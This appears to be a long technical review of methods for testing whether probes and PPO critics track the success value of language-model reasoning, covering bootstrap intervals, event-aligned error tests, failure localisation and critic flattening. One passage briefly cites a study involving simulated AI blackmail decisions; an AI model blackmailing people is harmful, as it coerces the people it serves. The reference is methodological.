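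A bootstrap by question deals with this. The tester draws questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, keeps all of each drawn question's answers and anchors, and recomputes the statistic. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Wang and colleagues also used 2,000 repetitions but resampled individual answers, and they note that their intervals apply to their fixed set of questions. Intervals for new questions would probably be wider. Neither version includes the variation from training the probe, so the tester should also retrain it on different samples of training questions.

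Small sets of sequences can produce false alarms even when the formulas are correct. Augenblick and Rabin simulated rational beliefs that jump because the evidence is highly informative. The movement test rejected these beliefs 35% of the time with 10 sequences and 5% of the time with 100. They suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. Twelve answers that start at 0.5 would reach that threshold on average, so it is a bare minimum for language models.

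Testing many positions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tester checks the average increment at 20 positions and uses the 5% level each time, exact values will fail at least one test about 64% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors. When results at different positions are correlated, the bootstrap gives a less strict threshold. In each repetition, the tester measures how far each resampled average lies from the original one, in standard errors, and keeps the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these largest distances becomes the threshold for all positions.

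A nonsignificant result is not enough to pass the test. If the interval for the slope b runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the data are compatible with both severe overreaction and considerable flattening. The tester should choose an acceptable range for the slope in advance, such as 0.8 to 1.2, and count the test as passed only if the whole interval falls inside it.

### From results to a diagnosis

The table gives the typical pattern for each fault on its own. "Biased" means a constant error, and "miscalibrated" means the scale of the predictions is wrong, as with the squared values. Real probes can have several faults at once, and noise can hide flattening by adding back the movement that flattening removes.

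| Diagnosis | Average increments | Regressions | Squared movement | Bellman residual | Monte Carlo changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Near zero | Final errors depend on features of the prefix; positive β if predictions move at all | Normal or slightly low | Near zero until the answer ends | Slope far above 1 or undefined; signs may still be right |
| Noisy | Near zero | Negative β; increments reverse | Too high, and higher with more anchors | Zero on average but large at single prefixes | Slope below 1, low correlation |
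| Biased | Near zero until answers finish | Nonzero α, other coefficients near zero | Close to normal | Near zero until the answer ends | Slope near 1, but predictions differ from measured values by a constant |
| Miscalibrated | Often nonzero | Nonzero α or β | Too high or too low | Often nonzero | Slope may differ from 1; correlation and sign accuracy can stay high |
| Consistent but inaccurate | Near zero | Earlier predictions explain nothing, but other features do | Normal | Near zero until the answer ends | Low correlation, with many changes missed |

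## Checking for jumps after errors and key steps

The value changes little at most steps, so a predictor can look acceptable on average and still miss the few changes that determine the answer. For example, a PPO critic missed the fall of 0.992 described earlier. An event-aligned test focuses on these changes. The tester marks errors, key insights and self-corrections in the text, aligns the answers at those points, and compares the change in the probe's prediction with the change in the Monte Carlo value.

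### Marking events and lining them up

Whoever marks the events should not see the probe's predictions or the measured values, or they will tend to choose sentences where those change. They should mark successful answers as well as failed ones, because an answer can recover from a sharp fall in measured value. Ko and colleagues found 358 answers with at least one such fall, and 32.4% of them still ended correctly.

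Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked where a small reasoning model's answers first became invalid. When the researchers aligned the answers at those points, the model's next-token uncertainty spiked there. However, a paragraph counted as invalid only if its error prevented a correct final answer, so the labels depended partly on what happened later. For a value test, the annotator should judge each step using only the text up to that point.

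Keywords are a poor way to mark events. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and first used words such as "wait" to identify self-corrections, but some of the inserted text contained such words. A probe predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy, but only 75.0% after a language model relabelled the same data. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) made a model answer early and tracked the probability of the correct answer. The model wrote "wait" both before the largest rise in that probability, while reconsidering, and after it, while rechecking a settled answer. A self-correction should therefore be marked at the point where the model replaces the faulty result.

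The tester then places one anchor just before the event, one just after it, and a few more at fixed distances, such as 50, 100 and 200 tokens later. Aligning answers by fraction completed would blur the timing. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, rescaled all answers to the same length and compared how much activations changed from token to token in correct and incorrect answers. For Qwen3-0.6B, the difference was largest near the end. This is weak evidence about when the answers diverged, because errors occurred in different places and incorrect answers tend to be longer. On Qwen3-4B, a score based on these changes still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so length does not explain the whole difference.

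Each event also needs matched positions without an event, where the token count, the measured value beforehand, and the next-token uncertainty are similar. Uncertainty is included because Zhu and colleagues found that it rises at errors. If the probe's prediction falls by 0.05 at errors and by 0.04 at matched positions, only 0.01 of the fall is specific to errors.

The tester can then report three results:

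- **Size:** the probe's average change at events minus its average change at matched positions, next to the same difference for the measured values.
- **Direction:** the share of events with a clear measured change at which the probe moved the same way.
- **Delay:** the number of tokens after the event before the probe has made half of the measured change.

An exact value function changes at the token where the chance of success changes. If a probe's prediction falls late after an error, the delay is a fault even if the prediction eventually reaches the right level, because its next changes are predictable.

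### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a model writes a routine step and then makes an error, and each measured value comes from 128 continuations.

| Position | Measured value | Probe | Probe minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the routine step | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Between the routine step and the error | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| After the error | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.45 |

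The measured value falls by 0.02 over the routine step, and the probe's output falls by 0.01. The measured change has a standard error of 0.05, so this comparison shows only that neither changed much.

At the error, the measured value falls by 0.63, about 13 standard errors, and the probe's prediction falls by 0.14. The probe moves in the right direction, so sign accuracy would count it as correct, but its fall is only 22% of the measured one. Subtracting the changes over the routine step leaves similar falls of 0.61 and 0.13. The odds of success fall by a factor of 20 when estimated from the continuations and by a factor of 1.9 when estimated from the probe.

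The probe's level is slightly too low before the error and 0.45 too high after it. Its first two readings did not reveal this overestimate. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe still predicts success for a prefix from which 85% of continuations fail.

The probe's later readings would show whether it is responding late or not responding. If the measured value stays at 0.15 and the probe's next readings are 0.35 and 0.17, the probe detected the drop late. If its readings stay near 0.60, the fault is value flattening. One event cannot show that the probe generally has either fault, so the tester repeats the comparison over many events and questions.

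### When errors and falls in value do not coincide

An error need not lower the value, because the model may recover from it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a large model planted an error in the first 100 tokens of other models' answers to grade-school maths problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%, while that of Command R7B, a much smaller model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. A good probe's prediction should therefore, on average, fall only slightly at such an error for R1 and steeply for Command R7B, even though a human would label the step wrong in both cases.

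Researchers who train process reward models often treat this mismatch as a defect of Monte Carlo labels. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) both warn that wrong steps can look correct because the model later fixes them. This objection is fair if the aim is to find wrong steps, but in a test of value, the probe should take the chance of recovery into account. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on different labels. Training on Monte Carlo labels gave the worst results at finding errors, despite using the most data, and training on human labels gave the best. Monte Carlo labels did better than human labels, however, when the task was to choose the best of eight answers.

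The value can also fall before any visible error, as in the Qwen3-4B answer described earlier. When Zhu and colleagues restarted their model from the last valid paragraph of failed answers, at least one continuation succeeded in only a little over 20% of cases. In most of the others, the value was probably already low before the labelled error, so a probe would be right if its prediction was already low and stayed low at the error.

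Key steps and self-corrections need the same test as errors. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks which final answer is most likely at each point. It uses "rescue" for cases where the correct answer becomes the most likely one only later, and "detour" for cases where the correct answer stops being the most likely and then becomes so again. A probe's prediction should rise as much as the measured value does at these recoveries, whether or not the text looks insightful.

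The standard should therefore be the measured change in value. But measured changes are noisy, which matters particularly when the tester searches for them token by token. Ko and colleagues call a token a cliff if the measured value falls by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. With their 64 continuations and a steady true value of 0.5, noise alone would make about 0.3% of tokens count as cliffs, or three in a 1,000-token answer.

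For Qwen3-8B, 48% of the cliffs were at tokens the model had given a probability above 0.99. Under the Bellman relation, such a token can't change the value by more than 0.01, so these cliffs are probably noise or side effects of restarting the model. Some cliffs are real, though. Ko and colleagues sampled fresh continuations around the first cliff in each failed answer. On a set of grade-school problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time from just before the cliff token and 23% of the time from just after it.

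### Natural and inserted errors

Natural errors are the most relevant to a value test because the policy itself produces them. But they are uneven and sometimes rare, so many researchers insert errors instead. For example, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) put one false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and checked whether the model recovered.

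A prefix with an inserted error still has a value, but the increment at the error need not average zero, because the policy did not write the error. The limits on how often large falls occur do not apply either. In the worked example, the policy could lower the value from 0.78 to 0.15 or below at most 26% of the time, but a tester can insert an error that does this in every answer. The right comparison for inserted errors is between the change in the probe's prediction and the measured change in value.

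The effect of changing a reasoning step varies greatly with the task. Jia and Mu took correct answers by Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, replaced a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong after 3.9% of the edits on grade-school maths, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Changing numbers in multistep arithmetic from the hard set raised the share to 64.5%. Some continuations might have failed without the edit, so a test of value predictions also needs continuations from the unedited prefix for comparison.

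A model's chance of solving a problem after an error also depends on the surrounding text. Silver and colleagues found that the reasoning model QwQ solved 66.4% of the grade-school problems after an error in an opening it had written itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. QwQ seemed to start checking its work only when the text was in its usual style.

Inserted text can also affect a probe directly. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models internally represent how unexpected the latest token was. They also found that activations related to uncertainty followed very different patterns depending on whether a model was reading its own text or another model's. A probe's prediction may therefore fall at an inserted error because the text is surprising, and a probe trained only on the model's own answers may predict poorly on text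 the model didn't write.

Sampling the error from the model avoids much of this problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) sampled replacement sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. In simulated blackmail decisions, these sentences changed the outcome much more than handwritten or transplanted ones did. In maths, however, the model ignored handwritten sentences only 9% of the time and its own sampled ones 32% of the time, so a tester cannot assume that inserted text always has too little effect.

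The tester can sample 100 possible next steps from one prefix and mark the ones that contain an error. If the predictions are exact values, their average change over all 100 steps should be zero. They should usually fall at the erroneous steps, and by as much as the measured value does.

### Harmless edits as controls

To find out what a probe responds to, the tester can make edits at the same place that should leave the chance of success unchanged:

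| Edit | What a fall in the probe would suggest |
|---|---|
| The correct step in different words | Sensitivity to wording |
| Another correct step, as long as the erroneous one | A response to any replaced text |
| An extra line break | Sensitivity to formatting |
| A correct phrase as improbable as the error | A response to surprise |
| A false remark that the solution does not use | A response to false statements, even harmless ones |

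The tester should sample continuations after these edits too, because an edit that looks harmless can change what the model writes next. For example, a line break might lead it to stop a calculation and state an answer. If the measured value falls, the probe should fall with it. If the value stays level but the probe falls as far as it does at real errors, the probe's drops at errors are not good evidence that it tracks value.

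### Selecting failed answers

Many studies look for errors only in failed answers. As the example with steps A and B showed, this selection makes even exact values fall on average. If the value before a step is V, and the values that can follow it have variance σ², the average increment among answers that eventually fail is

E[ increment | failure ] = −σ² / (1 − V)

Low next values are over-represented among failures because an attempt whose next value is v fails with probability 1 − v. Among successes, the value changes by +σ²/V on average.

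*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) selected one incorrect answer to each of 131 problems and sampled 32 continuations after every tenth of each answer's length. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did something similar with Qwen3-4B's failed answers to competition problems. In the examples shown, success rates were high from early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Such curves help find a good place to restart a failed answer, which was the paper's purpose. But the answers were chosen because they failed, so the downward trend does not show that values drift.

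Comparing the probe's predictions with Monte Carlo values at the same prefixes remains valid despite this selection. An exact prediction at any prefix equals the Monte Carlo value apart from noise, however the original answer continued.

### Locating the step where recovery is lost

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether probes can find the point of failure. They sampled 144,000 answers each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems and split them into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every incorrect answer, they estimated the value at the first few steps and then at every second step, mostly with 8 continuations and sometimes with 16.

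They called a prefix unrecoverable if the measured value was at most 0.1 there and at every later tested prefix. This gave three types of failure. A capability gap is unrecoverable from the start, a near miss never becomes unrecoverable, and a PIT becomes unrecoverable partway through, at what they call the PIT step. The table includes how often a probe trained on final outcomes missed each type, meaning it still gave a success probability of at least 0.5 at the last step.

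| Failure type | Share of failures, 4B and 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% and 53% | 72% and 80% |
| PIT | 39% and 38% | 71% and 82% |
| Near miss | 5% and 9% | 49% and 47% |

This probe, which Subhnil and colleagues call the confidence probe, was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81 for final correctness with both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text reached 0.78 and 0.77. But the probe usually ranked failures in the opposite order to their values. Near the end of an answer, a PIT has a measured value of at most 0.1 and a near miss has a higher one, so exact values should almost always rank the near miss higher. The probe ranked the PIT higher 67% of the time for the 4B model and 76% for the 8B model. After adjustment for answer length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the best value reached from the start,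 the gap in miss rates was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes on the measured success rates of prefixes. One version, which used final outcomes for correct answers and measured rates for incorrect ones, ranked the PIT higher only 36% and 40% of the time, which is closer to the order of the true values but still far from it. The two probes also differed in how they processed the sequence and weighted the steps, so the different labels may not explain the whole change.

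A separate classifier distinguished capability gaps from PITs with an AUROC of 0.67 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model, compared with 0.62 and 0.67 for the best baselines that didn't use activations. The classifier's input was a sparse encoding of the activations over a whole failed answer, so it cannot show when the failure happened.

To locate the PIT step, the researchers compared probes trained on final outcomes, on measured success rates and on the PIT step itself. The baseline was a length rule that always predicts the same fraction of the way through an answer. PIT steps tend to come late, with a median position of 70% for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so this rule is hard to beat. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the PIT step:

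| Training target | Model | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| Measured success rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| PIT step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Measured success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the length rule. The average of five probes trained on the PIT step beat it by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0) with one weighting of the training loss, but not clearly with another. So the activations may contain a little information about the PIT step that length does not provide.

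Comparing steps at similar positions also made a large difference. For the 8B model, the confidence probe's prediction was 0.035 lower at the PIT step than at other steps of the same answer, but only 0.005 lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the position-matched difference was indistinguishable from zero. These figures compare levels of the prediction, not its change from just before the PIT step to just after it. Some of the matched steps also come after the PIT step, when an exact value would be low too.

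The probes did poorly at finding failures, but these results are only moderate evidence against probes as estimates of value. The value was usually already low just before the PIT step, so at many PIT steps it crosses 0.1 through a small change rather than a large jump. Whether a step counts as the PIT step also depends on later values, which aren't available to a probe run on an unfinished answer.

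The labels are noisy too. With eight continuations, one success gives a measured value of 0.125, so the prefix is labeled recoverable. If the true value has fallen to 0.02, at least one of ten later prefixes will appear recoverable about 80% of the time, which moves the PIT step later. Remeasuring some prefixes with 16 continuations probably corrected part of this error. The continuations also stopped after 4,096 tokens, while the original answers could run to about 16,000, so a problem that needs a long solution could look like a capability gap.

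Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that over 85% of first errors occurred in the first 30% of an answer. They used a different model and different problems, but an early mistake can also come well before a late PIT step if the model can still recover for some time after the mistake. Noisy labels could produce the same pattern.

For the 4B model, the probe trained on measured success rates had a larger average absolute error (0.123) than always predicting zero (0.104). This comparison makes the probe look worse than it is, because absolute error, unlike squared error, favours predicting zero when most measured rates are zero. For example, if the true value is 0.05 and the tester samples eight continuations, predicting 0.05 gives an average absolute error of 0.066, while predicting zero gives 0.050.

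A software error shifted the positions at which the probes read activations by up to 512 tokens. For about half of the answers, the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat the tests with corrected positions, and they consider the noisy PIT labels the more important limitation. But a shift this large would invalidate a test of whether a probe's output changes at a particular token.

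## How PPO value heads perform against measured values

Studies of open models with up to 8 billion parameters have found that PPO critics mostly fail to follow how the value changes within an answer. One might have expected critics to come closer than probes to the true value function, because they usually train on far more answers and training can change all of their weights instead of only those of a small classifier.

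### Good overall fit, poor ranking of steps

In a 2024 paper, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems with PPO, after an extensive search for good settings. They measured the value of each prefix by sampling 256 continuations from it. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest measured value. The critic's accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

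When the researchers replaced the critic with an average over nine continuations from each prefix, the estimates identified the best step far more often. Near-ties between the five steps therefore do not explain the critic's result.

The critic's predictions were also often far from the measured values. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the measured value rose during training, but only to about 65%, compared with 70% to 90% for the nine-continuation estimates. The critic gave high predictions to some prefixes from which the model almost always failed, and low predictions to some from which it almost always succeeded.

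The critic still looked well trained by a standard measure, explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's squared error to the total variance of the values. It was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can reach this score without distinguishing between steps within an answer. Suppose 80% of the variance in values lies between answers and 20% within them. A critic that outputs each answer's average value at every token then has an explained variance of 0.8.

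The critic's error grew towards the end of the answer, while the error of the nine-continuation estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, whereas later steps are more varied. PPO training also diverged at temperature 1.0, the most varied sampling they tried. This fits their explanation, but a higher temperature also changes much else in training.

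### Little better than the average for the question

In normal PPO training the policy keeps changing, so a critic might lag behind it. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues froze the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained only the critic, using answers sampled in advance. They compared its predictions on number-heavy maths problems with the average reward of 40 answers to the same question, the kind of baseline GRPO uses. The table gives the mean absolute error against measured values. The setting λ controls how much the critic's training targets depend on its own later predictions, and at λ = 1 the target is just the outcome.

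| Estimate | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on new data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic on its own training data | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Group average (does not use λ) | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The critic was about as accurate as the group average on new data, and only slightly better on data it had trained on. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the group average from each of the critic's predictions, the differences clustered tightly around zero in all five subject areas.

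Matching the group average on a new question is not trivial, because the critic has to infer the question's difficulty without seeing 40 graded answers. But the critic can also read the answer so far, which seems to have helped it very little. With a larger policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the critic beat the group average by only 0.013 to 0.021, even on its own training data. Its error on the number-heavy problems was 0.159, between the errors of estimates from one continuation (0.223) and two (0.133). Each of these errors includes noise in the benchmark's reference values.

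The TD-based training of standard critics, which Chen and colleagues blame, cannot be the whole explanation, because the differences also cluster around zero at λ = 1, where the critic trains directly on outcomes.

Missing information also doesn't explain the critic's error well, because the policy's activations seem to contain information about progress that critic training did not extract. Chen and colleagues also estimated values by averaging the outcomes of other answers to the same question, giving more weight to answers with similar activations. This method requires no training, yet its error on general maths problems was 0.145, compared with 0.187 for the critic.

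### Flat predictions where measured values jump

To study how predictions change within an answer, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with PPO and compared the critic with measured values at neighbouring anchors. The measured changes covered a wide range, while the critic's changes were mostly near zero and sometimes went the wrong way. They selected the individual answers they plot for large measured changes, so these plots exaggerate how common jumps are. The comparison over all neighbouring anchors doesn't depend on that selection and shows the same mismatch.

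One possible cause is the critic's training loss. Li and colleagues used γ = λ = 1, so the target at every token is the answer's final outcome R. Let v₁ to v_T be the predictions in one answer and v̄ their average. Each error splits into two parts:

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus the cross term 2(vₜ − v̄)(v̄ − R). The cross term averages to zero over the answer, because deviations from an average sum to zero and v̄ − R is the same at every token. This leaves the decomposition given earlier, which is the squared error of the average prediction, (v̄ − R)², plus the variance of the predictions within the answer. The variance does not depend on R, so it penalizes a correct change in the prediction as much as a wrong one of the same size.

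### Why flat predictions are not optimal

The variance penalty might seem to make constant predictions the best choice, but the two-step example shows otherwise. The value there starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.7 after step A or 0.2 after step B. The table gives the average loss over the predictions before and after this step:

| Predictions | Fit of the average | Variance within the answer | Total loss |
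|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Exact values | 0.205 | 0.015 | 0.220 |

Exact values raise the variance slightly, but they improve the fit by three times as much. Wang and colleagues show that exact values are best in general. For a prefix s, the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to V(s) is 2(V(s) − E[R | s]), which is zero only when the prediction equals the true value. With unlimited data and capacity, a critic can meet this condition at every prefix separately.

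Real training data are limited, so beyond the first few tokens, almost every prefix occurs in only one sampled answer and has only one outcome. A critic could push its training loss close to zero by memorizing each answer's outcome and predicting it at every token, but its predictions would then be nearly constant within each answer. To learn how the chance of success changes from token to token, it has to generalize from different answers that contain similar steps.

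### Near-identical updates from neighbouring tokens

Li and colleagues propose a further cause, which concerns how the critic learns. Its last layer multiplies a vector of activations hₜ by a vector of weights to produce the prediction vₜ. The gradient of the squared error with respect to those weights is

gₜ = 2(vₜ − R) · hₜ

Neighbouring prefixes differ by only one token, so their activations are similar, and their errors usually have the same sign. Their gradients therefore point in nearly the same direction. In a failed answer of 4,000 tokens, the gradient from almost every token lowers the predictions both before and after the mistake. If the value fell at token 301, the critic can learn this only from the small difference between the activations at tokens 300 and 301.

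The researchers' measurements support this account. Activations and gradients within an answer stayed closely aligned throughout training, and the further apart two tokens were, the less alike their gradients were.

### Tests of the two explanations

Li and colleagues also tested for flattening outside language models, using FrozenLake, a simple environment in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. A square's value is the chance of reaching the goal from it. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. This is good evidence that flattening also occurs outside language models, but weaker evidence about its cause, because a larger grid also gives the critic less training data for each square.

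Sparse supervision is a more direct test. The researchers trained a critic only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus a position near the end of very long answers. Its squared error at the first three positions was 36%, 11% and 21% lower, respectively, than the standard critic's. They subtracted each answer's average before computing the error, so the improvement is in how values vary within an answer. However, they measured these errors at positions where the sparse critic had been trained. Each critic was also evaluated on its own policy, so the two predicted values for different models.

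Fewer redundant updates explain the improvement better than the variance penalty does. The decomposition holds for any set of positions, so the loss penalizes variation among the three chosen positions as strongly as it previously did among all tokens. The activations also became more varied within each answer. Their median effective rank, which measures how many independent directions they vary in, rose from 4.33 to 5.63.

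Yet redundancy does not fit all the results either:

| Positions that train the critic | Policy's average maths score |
|---|---|
| Every token | 37.6% |
| Three random positions | 36.6% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7% |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, plus the late position | 45.6% |

The closest two of three random positions are, on average, an eighth of the answer's length apart, so random placement should also have removed most of the redundancy. The table gives the policy's scores, not the critic's error, and scores can differ for other reasons. Still, both proposed causes predict some benefit from any three well-separated positions, and fixed placement seems to have mattered for a reason that neither explains.

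### Whether critics move in the right direction

Flat predictions could still be useful if their small changes had the right sign. Wang and colleagues tested this during PPO training of Qwen3-8B-Base. Among intervals in which the measured value changed at all, the change in the critic's prediction had the right sign 50.34% of the time after 100 updates and 45.91% after 500.

The critic's prediction rose by 0.036 over the interval described earlier in which the measured value fell by 0.992. With λ = 1, the advantage at the start of an interval minus the advantage at its end equals the change in predicted value. The critic therefore made the advantage 0.036 higher at the start of this interval than at its end, while the measured values would have made it 0.992 lower. The critic's prediction also fell across the correct counting step mentioned earlier, where the measured value rose.

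The critic could score below 50% on sign accuracy without having learned the changes backwards. For example, if 55% of the measured changes were rises and the critic's predictions drifted down slightly almost everywhere, its accuracy would be about 45%. The two checkpoints also cover different answers, because the policy had changed between them. Over the same period, the share of intervals with any measured change fell from 67.5% to 48.6%.

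A comparison with the policy held fixed avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues trained standard critics with squared error and with log loss, and compared them with a cumulative critic. The cumulative critic adds one number per token to a running total and converts the total to a probability, because exact values add up in this way on the log-odds scale. The table gives sign accuracy with 95% intervals:

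| Critic | All measured changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% (49.15 to 51.79) | 51.19% (49.57 to 52.69) |
| Standard, log loss | 50.70% (49.29 to 52.13) | 51.14% (49.54 to 52.74) |
| Cumulative, log loss | 52.71% (51.67 to 53.77) | 53.94% (52.59 to 55.33) |

Changing the loss made almost no difference. The cumulative design probably helped, but it got the direction right in only about 20 more of every 1,000 intervals.

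Measurement noise makes the critics look worse than they are, because it lowers sign accuracy towards 50%, even for exact values. If the true change equals one standard error, the measured direction is wrong about 16% of the time. Suppose that half of the intervals contain no real change, so their measured direction is random, and that noise never reverses the direction of the others. Exact values would then score 75%. The cumulative critic's 52.71% would correspond to 55.4% on the intervals with real changes, and the standard critic's 50.70% to 51.4%.

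Noise alone is unlikely to explain the cumulative critic's low score, though. If the critic were right about 90% of real changes, 93% of the intervals would have to be pure noise to bring its score down to 52.71%. In that case, excluding the noisier intervals should have raised the score sharply, but it rose by only about one point.

After 500 updates of full PPO training, the accuracy gap between the critics was larger, at 6.8 points. The cumulative critic was still only about 52.7% accurate, and more than half of the gap came from the standard critic falling below 50%.

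### An improvement that may not come from the critic

Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gain, of 15 to 20 points, in how often the critic's advantage had the same sign as a reference advantage computed from measured values. This gain is probably mostly an artefact. With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the predicted value. If the prediction lies strictly between 0 and 1, the advantage is always positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, however bad the prediction is. The reference advantage has the same sign unless the measured value exactly equals the outcome, in which case it is zero and they count a mismatch.

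The score therefore depends heavily on how often all continuations end the same way as the original answer. If they do so at two neighbouring anchors, the measured change between them is zero. The policy trained with the standard critic had many more intervals with no measured change, and the difference between the two policies closely follows the reported gain:

| Updates | Gain in advantage sign accuracy | Difference in share of intervals with a measured change |
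|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 18.9 points |

More direct evidence comes from competition problems outside the training data, where the cumulative critic had a lower absolute error than the standard critic at every tested position. Its error still grew towards the end of the answer, as Kazemnejad and colleagues had found for their critic.

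The cumulative critic's outputs also suggest that it is far from a true value function. Its first output, which sets the prediction for the prompt, had a mean of −0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.005 in log-odds, so its first prediction was about 0.49 for nearly every question, easy or hard. On an easy question, later predictions would have to rise predictably to reach the true value, and a predictable rise violates the Bellman relation.

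The later outputs had a standard deviation of 0.0021. A fall from 0.65 to 0.35 at one token is a change of 1.24 in log-odds. If the reported standard deviation covers individual tokens, a change that large could occur at most about once in 350,000 tokens. So even a critic designed to track changes can hardly represent a sharp jump at a single token.

### Better rankings alongside flatter predictions

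Li and colleagues' critic became better at ranking answers during training while its predictions became flatter. They measured ranking by averaging the predictions in each answer and computing the AUROC of these averages for predicting the outcome. They measured flattening by the share of the total variance in predictions that lay within answers. Because the AUROC pooled answers to different questions, the critic could improve it by learning which questions were hard. Learning this would also explain why the critic in Chen and colleagues' study stayed so close to the group average.

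With sparse supervision both measures rose, so good ranking does not require flat predictions.

PPO can improve a policy even when its critic is flat. In Li and colleagues' experiment, standard PPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average maths score from 18.0% to 37.6%. With λ = 1, PPO subtracts the critic's prediction for a prefix from the outcome, and that prediction is the same whichever token the policy chooses next. An error in the prediction therefore makes the policy's updates noisier but does not change their expected direction, at least before PPO's clipping and repeated updates on the same batch take effect. Successful PPO training is thus weak evidence that the critic has learned accurate values.

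## Comparing PPO value heads with probes on critic-free models

PPO critics mostly give flat predictions within an answer, so a probe on a model trained without a critic might track value better. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing the TD errors of PPO value heads with those of probes on GRPO-trained models, though existing work covers parts of the question. A fair test requires more than comparing the two predictors' scores.

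### Why the obvious comparison misleads

A probe on a GRPO-trained model could track measured values better than a PPO model's critic even if GRPO-trained models don't represent value better. The critic is usually a separate network, so its poor performance is weak evidence about the PPO policy's own activations, and a probe on those might do just as well as the GRPO probe. The critic and the probe also learn from different data. The critic sees far more answers, but they come from a policy that keeps changing, while the probe's come from a frozen one.

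The two predictors also have different targets, because each policy has its own values. A stronger policy has values nearer 1, with less movement to track. A predictor that gives the correct starting value and never moves has an average squared error of 0.25 on a question the policy solves half the time, but only 0.09 on one it solves 90% of the time, so it looks almost three times as accurate on the easier question. Sign accuracy can instead make the stronger policy's predictor look worse, because noise lowers sign accuracy more when fewer intervals contain a real change.

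### A matched design

A fair comparison starts both training runs from the same base model and dataset. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) matched PPO and GRPO on starting policy, update objective and number of answers per update. In more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models, PPO generally did better with small batches, and GRPO tended to catch up with larger ones. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 answers per update, GRPO tied with the two PPO versions that relied least on the critic's later predictions. Batches that large may therefore give a tester two policies of similar strength.

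That study's critics also received the reference answer and a solution, which a probe on the policy doesn't get, so the tester would need to give the critic only the prefix. At the largest batch size, GRPO sampled 16 answers per question and PPO only one, so each PPO update covered 16 times as many questions. The tester can give PPO the same groups of answers as GRPO.

After training, the tester freezes both policies and compares five predictors. The last column gives the likely meaning if a predictor clearly beats the one in the row above it:

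| Predictor | Whose success it predicts | Meaning of a better score than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| PPO critic | PPO policy | |
| Probe on the critic's activations | PPO policy | The critic contains information that its output does not use |
| Probe on the PPO policy | PPO policy | The policy's activations are more informative than the critic's |
| Probe on the GRPO policy | GRPO policy | Training without a critic leaves value easier to read |
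| Probe on the base model | Base model | GRPO training made value harder to read |

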